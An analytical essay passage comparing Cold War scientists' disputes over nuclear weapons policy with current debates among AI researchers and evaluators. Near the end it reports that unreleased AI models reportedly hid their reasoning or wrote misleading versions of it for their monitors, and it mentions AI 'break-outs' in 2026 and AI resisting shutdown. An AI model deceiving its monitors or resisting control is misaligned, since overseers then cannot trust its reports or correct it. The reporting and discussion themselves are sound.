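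Their forecasts about the Soviet Union were further apart. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that if the United States did not build the Super, the Soviets would not either. Strauss thought "a government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. Oppenheimer was probably wrong. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that both countries began high-priority programmes around the start of 1950. Lawrence and Alvarez were also wrong to think the Soviets were ahead.

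The deepest disagreement was about values. McMahon asked Truman what the moral difference was between burning 1,000 square miles with one Super and destroying the same area with 143 atomic bombs. The Joint Chiefs thought it foolish to argue in wartime about whether one weapon was more immoral than another. Lee DuBridge, a physicist on the advisory committee, replied to this kind of argument that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should try to improve it. He had calculated that the Super would destroy a given area two or three times more cheaply than atomic bombs, so his argument did not depend on the Super being a poor weapon.

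Strauss and the physicist Henry Smyth agreed about Soviet capabilities, but that did not settle whether the United States needed a Super. On a single sheet of paper, Strauss asked whether the Soviets could make one and whether they might try, and Smyth wrote "yes" to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could risk not having one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether the country could risk the international situation it was helping to create.

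### Truman's decision

The argument was secret until 18 November, when the *Washington Post* published a story prompted by a senator's slip on television. Truman responded by forbidding officials and scientific advisers to discuss the subject in public. He asked for advice from Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was by then Secretary of State. Acheson's opinion mattered most. After listening to Oppenheimer, he asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

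On 31 January 1950 the three men recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, although Lilienthal was reluctant. Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. His *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) described the decision as continuing existing work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Six weeks later he ordered an all-out programme. Fuchs had confessed to spying four days before the first order, but the case became public only after it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the revelations definitely influenced the second order.

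The scientists' divisions were probably not the main reason they lost. Their official advice was nearly unanimous. In November, all eight General Advisory Committee members who had attended its meeting and three of the five commissioners were opposed to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them. Galison and Bernstein call his decision "virtually inevitable", given his own inclinations, his respect for Acheson and his worry about Congress. Teller and Lawrence did make it easier for him. McMahon and Strauss could say that great physicists agreed with them, and two of the opposing commissioners had begun to waver by late January. But even if every physicist had sided with Conant, the Joint Chiefs would still have called it intolerable for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon, and Acheson would still have distrusted Stalin.

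The public might have been more open to a compromise than Truman was. In a Gallup poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent approved of trying to make the bomb and 18 per cent disapproved. About half, however, would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before deciding. Dean had proposed something similar, but the public did not hear about the choice until Truman had nearly made it.

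Once the decision was public, the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) described American scientists as "of many minds on many issues". The Federation asked for a new commission on atomic policy. Twelve physicists, including Bethe and Seitz, asked the government to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first. Truman told reporters that he saw no need for a commission and no use in "getting all steamed up". Bethe later worked on the bomb.

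The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, well within the committee's five-year estimate. York thought that if Truman had taken the committee's advice, the Soviets would most probably have tested theirs in 1957 or 1958 instead of 1955, because they would not have had the American test to learn from. Even if they had still tested in 1955, he thought the United States would have caught up within months. He put the chance of avoiding the weapon altogether at much less than even, but thought it was worth a small risk. His reconstruction of the engineering is plausible, but it is less certain that Americans would have waited calmly while the Soviets tested first.

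### Pauling, Teller and the test ban

The next big dispute, over nuclear testing, took place in public. In 1957 Linus Pauling started an appeal for an end to all nuclear tests. Two thousand American scientists signed within two weeks and 11,000 scientists around the world within months, according to Gronlund (2023) in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. Teller became the best-known defender of testing, and he and Pauling debated on television in San Francisco in February 1958.

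Pauling and Teller disagreed in part about the facts of fallout, as viewers must have thought. Pauling assumed that even a tiny dose of radiation did some harm, whereas Teller thought that very small doses might do none. But much of the quarrel was about how to describe a small risk. Teller and the physicist Albert Latter compared the danger to one person with that of being an ounce overweight. Pauling multiplied the danger by the world's population and spoke of many thousands of deaths and birth defects. Both could be right, because a risk of one in 100,000 is trivial to most individuals but meant almost 30,000 victims in a world of nearly three billion people.

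Better measurements of fallout would not have settled the dispute between Teller and Pauling, because they also disagreed about what the tests were for. Teller wanted to develop new weapons, including bombs that produced less fallout, and did not trust the Soviet Union to keep a ban. Pauling thought the arms race was the greater danger.

Detecting underground tests was a more technical question, and experts supplied both sides with arguments. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could identify explosions down to roughly five kilotons, a quarter the force of the Nagasaki bomb. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test. American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than expected, so more small explosions could be mistaken for earthquakes. Latter then calculated that a country could muffle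 an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Bethe supported a ban, but he checked the theory and found it correct.

Bethe and Teller could therefore agree on the physics of the cavity and still disagree about the treaty. Teller thought the Soviets would cheat if they could, while Bethe doubted they would dig an enormous hole in secret for a few small tests. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by leaving underground tests legal.

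An American test in a salt cavity in 1966 showed that muffling worked, so Gronlund goes a little too far in writing that seismologists later debunked the cavity argument. Their better point was that a cheat would struggle to hide an explosion large enough to be worth the trouble. An experiment settled a related dispute over how to measure the size of underground tests. American and Soviet officials had disagreed for years until 1988, when each country let the other's scientists measure one of its explosions by both competing methods. The remote seismic method that the Soviets preferred proved good enough, and a treaty signed in 1974 came into force in 1990.

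### The missile-defence debate of 1969

In the late 1960s the United States was preparing to build Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles. Bethe and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Scientific American* in 1968 that an attacker could defeat such a system with decoys and other tricks. They also thought it would encourage the Soviets to build more missiles. When people near Chicago learned that interceptors were coming to their area, scientists from the nearby Argonne laboratory gave them fact sheets and talks. Gronlund describes Pentagon officials who came to brief the public and found an angry audience that already knew the arguments.

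In March 1969 Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would protect missile silos instead of cities. This moved the interceptors away from most of the protesters but did not end the dispute. At Senate hearings that spring, Bethe, York and several former presidential science advisers criticised the system. Teller, Wigner and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter supported it.

The senators even heard two different calculations of how many American land-based missiles would survive a surprise attack in the mid-1970s. George Rathjens of MIT calculated about a quarter, and Wohlstetter about 5 per cent. They had made different assumptions about how much blast a silo could withstand, which was a matter of fact at the time. They also differed on what warheads the Soviets would have and whether the Soviets could quickly replace missiles that failed, which were not yet matters of fact.

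In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America, the professional body for this kind of analysis, largely sided with Wohlstetter and criticised his opponents' professional conduct. Rathjens and his allies thought the committee had ignored their main point, that Safeguard would not protect the missiles whichever figure was right. The Senate had already voted in August 1969, when an amendment to stop Safeguard failed on a 50–50 tie and the Vice President added his vote against it. In 1972 a treaty with the Soviet Union strictly limited such systems.

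### Gilpin's three schools

The best-known explanation of these quarrels is by the political scientist Robert Gilpin. In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), he traced them to the scientists' political assumptions, above all about the Soviet Union and what drove the arms race. Charles Ferguson, a later president of the Federation of American Scientists, summarised the three schools in an essay of the same title.

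The control school began with the Franck Report and put international agreement first. Ferguson counts Pauling as a member. Scientists who believed in "finite containment" accepted that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union, but they wanted to limit how powerful those weapons became and hoped to keep negotiating. Most of the advisers who opposed the Super held this view. Teller and Lawrence believed in "infinite containment". They thought control could work only in a completely open world, so the United States had to keep looking for better weapons until the political conflict was over.

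Gilpin's schools explain why a new measurement rarely ended an argument, and why someone who opposed the hydrogen bomb was likely to favour a test ban and oppose missile defence, although the physics of the three subjects had little in common. But the schools describe positions better than people. Lawrence had opposed the Super on moral grounds in late 1945. Fermi supported it during the war, opposed it in 1945, urged work on it in 1947 and opposed it again in 1949. Gilpin was not neutral himself. In *Mixing Science with Politics*, a review of Gilpin's book, Levine found his personal position especially noticeable in his account of the first Geneva talks.

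*Containing science*, a thesis on scientists who worked for disarmament, finds that they rarely acted together. Pauling appealed to the public, Rabinowitch preferred informal diplomacy, and Bethe worked inside the government.

### What the disputes cost the scientists

Moore (2007), in *Disrupting Science*, finds that scientists' political organising between 1945 and 1975 helped to weaken their own political authority, even as scientific claims became more important in political debate. This partly supports the view that the scientists squandered their authority by disagreeing in public, because a senator who could find a Nobel laureate for each side might as well ignore both. But Moore also blames fallout, pollution, thalidomide and the growth of regulation, so the quarrels were only one cause among several.

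Gilpin, by contrast, thought that governments avoided error best when scientists "of opposed political persuasions are pitted against one another", ideally in studies lasting several months, with experts from inside and outside the government. The hydrogen bomb decision supports him, since the advisory committee had a single weekend and the public had no say. The missile-defence debate does too. Without Bethe and his allies, the senators would have heard only the Pentagon's account of a system it wanted to build, and they would probably not have come within one vote of stopping it.

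But the 1969 debate also shows the limits of open argument. Congress was better informed about which questions to ask than about the answers. Few senators are likely to have followed the dispute between Rathjens and Wohlstetter, and many probably chose whichever figure suited the vote they already meant to cast. A professional society took two years to give its opinion on the dispute.

These cases suggest that a dispute among experts mainly helps the side that only needs to block something. A treaty banning all tests needed two-thirds of the Senate, and its opponents could point to doubts about detection. The Pentagon needed money from Congress for Safeguard, and opponents could point to doubts about whether it would work. In January 1950 nobody could block Truman, so doubts about the Super did its opponents little good.

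Unity did not guarantee quick success. In the 1980s 6,500 academic scientists and engineers pledged to refuse money from Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme, known as Star Wars. A study by the American Physical Society then concluded that at least a decade of research would be needed just to judge whether the programme's beam weapons could work. Gronlund, who co-wrote a report on the boycott at the time, says the study found the programme unworkable, but its conclusion was more cautious than that. Despite so much expert opinion against it, the programme lasted until 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

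### Experiments on expert agreement

Psychologists have tested what happens when people learn how far experts agree, mostly in studies about climate change. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues published an experiment with 1,104 Americans, some of whom read that 97 per cent of climate scientists thought human-caused climate change was happening. Reading this raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points, but had much smaller effects on their own beliefs and their support for action.

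Later studies found the same pattern. In 2022, Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Messages about scientific consensus raised people's estimates of agreement among scientists by 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect, but moved their beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. In 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues reported testing consensus messages about climate change on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

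Fewer experiments have tested the effects of disagreement. Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen reported in 2014 that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. If the same is true of other subjects, a few dissenters can do real damage to a campaign, while near-unanimity will help it only a little.

These experiments don't show how legislators behave, because the participants were ordinary people who read a short message and answered questions a few minutes later. A senator hears from experts over months, has staff to check what they say, worries about party leaders and voters, and can choose his own witnesses. McMahon did not come across Lawrence and Teller by chance and then consider how many physicists agreed with them. The experiments also mostly concern agreement about facts, and such agreement did not stop the AEC's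 commissioners from splitting over the Super.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers are much less united on catastrophic risk than climate scientists are on warming. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues ran the largest survey so far of AI researchers' views on this risk. They invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15 per cent, replied. The invitations gave little hint of the questions about extinction, but nobody knows what the other 85 per cent think.

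The wording of the question affected the answers. One group of respondents gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the average to 16 per cent. Another group gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same disaster, and their median was 10 per cent. Careful estimates would not put the second probability above the first, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the disaster. Mentioning a specific cause apparently made the disaster easier to imagine.

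Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet 68 per cent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Either side can quote this survey truthfully, but it is most useful as evidence against the claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes the danger seriously.

Severin Field put a different question to 111 AI experts in a smaller survey published in 2025, and 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they read the arguments, or perhaps people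 who find the subject unconvincing don't bother to read about it. Both surveys predate the break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which may have changed some minds.

### Researchers who reject the warnings

LeCun has given several reasons for thinking the fears are exaggerated. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it, and that human-level AI will need a different design. He also thinks that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers need not build it in. He expects that they can make AI safer step by step, as they did with jet engines. His first argument concerns today's designs and may soon be out of date. The others would matter more if he is right, but people who worry about instrumental convergence fear that an AI will resist control to finish whatever it is doing, whether or not it wants to dominate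 anyone.

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and colleagues from the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded argued that extinction from AI did not deserve to be a global priority. Gardels sets out their reasons in *An ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ For The Progenitors Of AI*. Species die out because others compete with them for resources, hunt them or change their environment, and the group thought that none of this applied to AI at the time. They also argued that AI depends on people to keep it running, so a superintelligent system would presumably want to preserve them. This is a reasonable description of AI in 2023, but as a forecast it assumes that AI will keep needing people, which is what the two sides dispute.

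Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adapt slowly. That would leave time for ordinary safety engineering and regulation. They also doubt that a more intelligent system automatically becomes more powerful, since people decide how much authority to give it.

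In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the nearest thing to Gilpin's proposed study. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss their disagreement for weeks. At the end the worried group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 per cent, and the sceptics at about 0.1 per cent. But over the next thousand years, their estimates were 40 and 30 per cent. The two groups disagreed far more about how fast AI would develop and how well society would respond this century than about whether it could ever be dangerous. Their dispute was mostly about forecasts, whereas the physicists of 1949 had disagreed most deeply about values.

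Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues also worried that talk of extinction would distract people from surveillance, disinformation, military misuse and lost jobs. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments testing this idea with 10,800 participants. People who read headlines about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the harms AI was already causing. This suggests that reading such headlines once does not distract people from those harms, but it does not show whether a committee with a limited number of hearings would neglect one problem for the other.

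Researchers who agree about the danger still disagree about the remedy, so a senator who believes them may still not know what to put in a bill. Hinton and Bengio want a ban on superintelligence until scientists know how to build it safely. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, and Kokotajlo wants a slowdown that the United States and China can verify.

The Senate's AI bill stalled in September 2026 because of the recess, state laws and rivalry with China, so its opponents hardly needed LeCun. If Congress takes it up again, they will be able to call expert witnesses as easily as McMahon did. They will also need less from those witnesses, because they only have to persuade enough senators to wait, while McMahon had to persuade a president to start a programme.

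## Access and independence inside government

Most of the physicists who argued over missile defence in 1969 spoke at public hearings, after the Pentagon had already chosen a system. Access lets scientists speak to officials before a decision, and independence lets them give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs, their clearances or the chance to advise again. The proposed condition requires both, because an adviser who only tells a president what he wants to hear changes nothing, and a critic whom no official will meet has to work through the public.

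Government advisers find it hard to have both access and independence. Officials decide whom to consult, so advisers who want to be consulted again have a reason to soften bad news. Advisers who see secret information must keep it secret, so when they lose an argument they often cannot tell the public what was wrong with the decision. They may also come to share the assumptions of the people they work with, an influence that is harder to notice than a threat.

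### Three advisory bodies after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could do this could probably also carry a warhead to the United States. Truman had created a committee of scientific advisers in 1951, but it belonged to an office for defence mobilisation and rarely saw the president. Its chairman, Isidor Rabi, had opposed the hydrogen bomb and defended Oppenheimer. Rabi met Eisenhower on 15 October and suggested appointing a full-time science adviser. Eisenhower chose James Killian, the president of MIT, and moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC).

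JASON began in 1960, when a group of mostly young physicists agreed to spend part of each summer on technical problems for the Pentagon. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in September 1961. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* (2016), the Federation had put such an agency on its agenda by 1960. As a senator that year, John F. Kennedy had proposed a similar research institute, so he needed little persuading as president.

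| | PSAC | ACDA | JASON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose its members or head | The president | The president, with the Senate's consent | Existing members chose new ones |
| Who paid | The White House | Congress, through the agency's own budget | At first the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, later other agencies too |
| Secret information | Broad access on subjects the president cared about | Access for negotiations and research | Access to what each study needed |
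| Publication | With White House permission | Official reports, including one a year to Congress | Unclassified studies, usually with the sponsor's permission |

No law protected PSAC, so a president could abolish it at will. He could not abolish ACDA on his own, but he could replace its director. Most PSAC and JASON members had university posts to go back to, which made it easier to disagree with officials. But universities also depended on government money. Moore finds that federal spending on scientific research and education rose from $50 million in 1939 to nearly $15 billion in 1970, and that most federal money for science between 1947 and 1960 came from the Defense Department.

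### PSAC and the test ban

Before Sputnik, Eisenhower heard about nuclear testing mainly from Strauss, who chaired the AEC and opposed a ban. In June 1957 Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to the White House, where they told the president that a few more years of tests could produce bombs with almost no fallout. PSAC gave him a second opinion. Early in 1958 Bethe led a panel that studied whether the United States could detect Soviet tests. That April PSAC concluded that a ban would favour the United States, which was ahead in weapon design, and Killian told the president so. On 28 April Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides meet to work out how to monitor a ban.

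Eisenhower had other reasons to act. The Soviet Union had just announced that it would stop testing, and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wanted a good reply. But the AEC and the Pentagon were warning him against a ban on technical grounds, and he could hardly have overruled them without scientists of his own.

The conference of experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The three American delegates were Lawrence and two members of PSAC, James Fisk of Bell Laboratories and Robert Bacher of Caltech. Both governments presented the meeting as purely technical, but the experts had to bargain. Western scientists thought the world would need about 650 monitoring stations to identify explosions as small as one kiloton, while the Soviet side suggested little more than 100. They settled on 180, which looked like a scientific finding but was partly a compromise. When new data cast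 doubt on that figure the following winter, opponents of a ban could say that the scientists had been wrong.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty and to suspend American tests for a year once talks began. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Eisenhower's offer is the best example of PSAC's influence on a decision.

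Kennedy's science adviser, the MIT engineer Jerome Wiesner, wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests. Wiesner later recalled that when he told Kennedy on a wet day that rain brought down fallout, Kennedy looked out of the window and asked whether there was fallout in that rain. Wiesner's access also caused trouble with the Soviet Union. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet soil, apparently because his officials believed that Wiesner and the American negotiator Arthur Dean had privately said that number would be enough. The United States wanted at least seven, and Khrushchev felt cheated.

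The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up on a complete ban and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Other underground tests remained legal, whatever their size. The treaty did not prohibit countries from building nuclear weapons or using them in war, and it did not provide for inspectors. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, after Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff a vigorous programme of underground tests.

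The treaty reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race. Tests had almost doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the air, and that amount began to fall soon after the treaty. France and China did not sign, and Gronlund notes that they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its nuclear tests after the treaty.

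PSAC shares the credit with many others. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and people outside government had already made fallout a political problem. Gronlund describes how Joseph Rotblat, a British physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. Moore describes the work of the Committee for Nuclear Information, which scientists and other citizens formed in the late 1950s to tell the public about the health effects of fallout. This pressure gave Kennedy more reason to want a treaty. Without PSAC, Eisenhower would probably not have started serious negotiations in 1958, though Kennedy might still have accepted a ban limited to tests that were easy to detect.

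### JASON and the Vietnam War

In the summer of 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked JASON to study the war in Vietnam. Forty-seven scientists took part, including some from outside the group. They concluded that bombing North Vietnam had "no measurable direct effect" on its ability to support the fighting in the South. This advice was very unwelcome, but McNamara, who was already losing faith in the bombing, took it seriously and cited the study when he argued for limiting the bombing.

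The scientists also proposed an alternative. Aircraft would drop small mines and sensors across the routes North Vietnam used to send men and supplies south, and signals from the sensors would direct other aircraft to targets. McNamara ordered work on the barrier within weeks. Many of the scientists hoped it would replace the bombing of the North, but President Lyndon Johnson continued the bombing alongside it. The air force used the sensors over Laos until early 1973, at a cost of nearly $1 billion a year, and nobody has shown that they stopped enough traffic to change the war.

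JASON had access and a good deal of independence, but it had accepted McNamara's question of how to fight the war more effectively. It gave him a correct criticism of the bombing and a new weapon, and the weapon had more effect on the war. The criticism stayed secret until 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked official history of the war. If the scientists had spoken publicly in 1966, they might have strengthened the opposition to the bombing, but they would have broken the law and McNamara would never have consulted them again.

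Four scientists in the group, including Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, also studied whether nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. Dyson recalled that they chose the subject themselves after hearing an official talk casually about using one. In their 1967 report, they argued that the weapons would gain the United States little and might lead others to use them against American bases. There is little evidence that Johnson seriously considered using nuclear weapons, so it is impossible to say whether the report prevented anything.

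The leak made JASON's members targets of protest. In 1972, protesters in Paris stopped Murray Gell-Mann, a Nobel laureate in physics, from lecturing. Moore describes crowds that jeered elite scientists at meetings and lined up outside their homes, and critics who held the scientists as responsible for the war as the generals. Most of the protesters could not have known about any unwelcome advice that was still secret. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's second science adviser, had helped suggest the barrier study. He stopped advising the Pentagon in 1968 in protest against the war, which made his opposition public but ended his access there.

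### Nixon's dismissal of his advisers

Nixon's advisers caused him trouble almost from the start. In 1969 his staff withdrew an offer for Franklin Long to head the National Science Foundation because Long opposed the administration's missile-defence system. Long, a chemist, had served on the President's Science Advisory Committee and at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. After scientists protested, Nixon admitted the mistake and renewed the offer, but Long declined.

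Nixon also wanted the government to keep funding a supersonic airliner. In 1969 his science office asked a panel led by Richard Garwin, then a member of PSAC, to review the project. The panel recommended that the government withdraw its support, but Nixon rejected the advice and kept the report secret. In 1970 Garwin testified against the airliner in Congress, relying on public information rather than the panel's report. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, and the White House released the report that August, after a lawsuit.

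Garwin thought that an adviser owed the president confidentiality about the advice but could still speak publicly about the subject. This was reasonable, since an aircraft's noise and cost were not state secrets. Nixon's staff could also reasonably object that a president will not confide in people who may testify against him the next year. Presidents would probably have consulted fewer advisers if all of them had behaved like Garwin, but his testimony let Congress hear from the person who knew the project's faults best before it voted.

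In January 1973, soon after his re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of PSAC's members and did not replace them. He moved the science adviser's civilian duties to the head of the National Science Foundation. The official reason was to shrink the White House staff. PSAC had also been losing influence for years, because the Pentagon and the National Security Council had their own experts. But the quarrels over missile defence and the airliner had left it with few supporters in the White House, and they probably explain why Nixon abolished the committee instead of appointing new members.

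ACDA also lost about a third of its budget and most of its senior officials that year. It had helped negotiate the first strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union, which some senators thought too generous. The law that created ACDA kept it in existence until 1999, but did not stop Nixon from putting people in charge who were less likely to oppose him.

### The Pentagon's attempt to end JASON's contract

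JASON outlived both bodies. In March 2019 the Pentagon's research office told MITRE, the nonprofit that managed JASON, that it would not renew the group's contract. The Pentagon said that it expected to need fewer studies and that ending the arrangement made economic sense. Other agencies ordered their JASON studies through the same contract, so the decision threatened all the group's work. Some members suspected that officials had tired of their criticism, but nobody has produced good evidence of this.

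The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, wanted JASON's advice and offered a temporary contract within weeks. In December Congress told the Pentagon to keep using the group. JASON was still advising the government when Gronlund wrote about it in 2023, the year it completed a report for the National Science Foundation on protecting research from foreign interference. One angry president could end PSAC because it had no other customer, but JASON had several, and one was willing to pay when another was not.

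### What insiders and outsiders achieved

Insiders did best when a president was undecided or wanted technical support for something he was already inclined to do. Eisenhower was in this position in 1958, as was Bill Clinton in 1995, when he had to decide whether to give up all nuclear tests, including the very small ones some officials wanted to keep. JASON's members could study secret information about the warheads. Without it, an outside seismologist could explain how to detect cheating but could not assure Clinton that American bombs would still work. JASON found no technical reason against signing a permanent ban, provided that the United States could withdraw in an emergency. Gronlund thinks its study had a large effect on Clinton's decision to sign in 1996.

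Outsiders did better at stopping programmes that needed money from Congress. Mian and colleagues credit public campaigns and scientist critics with helping to bring about the test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Outsiders, unlike PSAC, could also say that the government was misleading people. But they had little influence on decisions they did not know about, and they could not make their case to the president in private while he was still undecided.

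Garwin and Bethe could do both jobs because they had secure posts and were too useful for officials to ignore for long. Few younger scientists had that protection. The historian Benjamin Wilson doubts that even the leading arms control advisers were as independent as they seemed.

### AI researchers with shares in their companies

AI researchers at frontier companies have excellent access to at least one set of decision-makers. They see models months before the public and can argue with the people who decide whether to train or release them. But most of them also own shares or expect to. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September for potentially record-breaking IPOs while assuring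 governments that their models were safe. Anthropic has since gone public.

A researcher who owns shares in their company can lose money by giving an effective warning, because the company may dismiss them and the warning may lead to delays or rules that make the shares worth less. Members of PSAC could lose their influence by opposing a weapon, but hardly any of them stood to lose a fortune. People have good reason to believe a shareholder who warns against the product, because the warning puts the shareholder's own money at risk. They have more reason to doubt a shareholder who says the company is managing the risks well.

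OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. The crisis had endangered a pending share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion, which gave nearly everyone on the staff a financial reason to side with him. Many employees also liked Altman or distrusted the board, which had explained itself badly, so nobody can tell how much the money mattered.

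The employees' doubts have since become more serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

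Two dozen anonymous sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to call a reporter. But their account fits what some of their colleagues have said under their own names. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who supported Coxon in September, told Fortune (2026) that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones. Coxon made a similar claim in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), adding that executives and senior researchers spoke more mildly to the press than in private. Mills' sources, by contrast, thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both accounts could be right if senior researchers are more worried than the people who run the companies, or if executives are worried but act as though they were not.

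Neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. The staff may have helped bring about these changes, but so may the summer's break-outs, which gave executives their own reasons for caution.

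### What METR could see and publish

Outside evaluators are supposed to have the independence that employees lack. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially. Most of Anthropic's safety researchers would presumably fail that test. The company announced in October that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access" so that METR could tell the public about risks without publishing the company's secrets.

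Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR had also shown that it would criticise a company that was cooperating with it. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of another review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or removed any passage from it, but did neither.

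METR's most important study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included test scores for unreleased models, measurements from several stages of training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from these records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

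Most of METR's team concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR controlled this conclusion but not which evidence readers could see. It reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster. METR could tell readers that something important was missing and whether its findings depended on it.

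The missing evidence matters a great deal. The main public evidence is an index of test scores, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. According to Brinsa, other reasonable analyses of the same scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A sceptic who sees only those figures could fairly conclude that little has changed, and would have to trust METR about the unpublished evidence. METR itself thought readers had to rely on its judgement more than they ideally should.

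Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR could not restrain Anthropic. Gyges cited METR's admission that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. METR was also small, and Anthropic could end its access at any time. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors was too generous, because bank supervisors have legal powers.

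But METR did use the independence it had. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of its Risk Report that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

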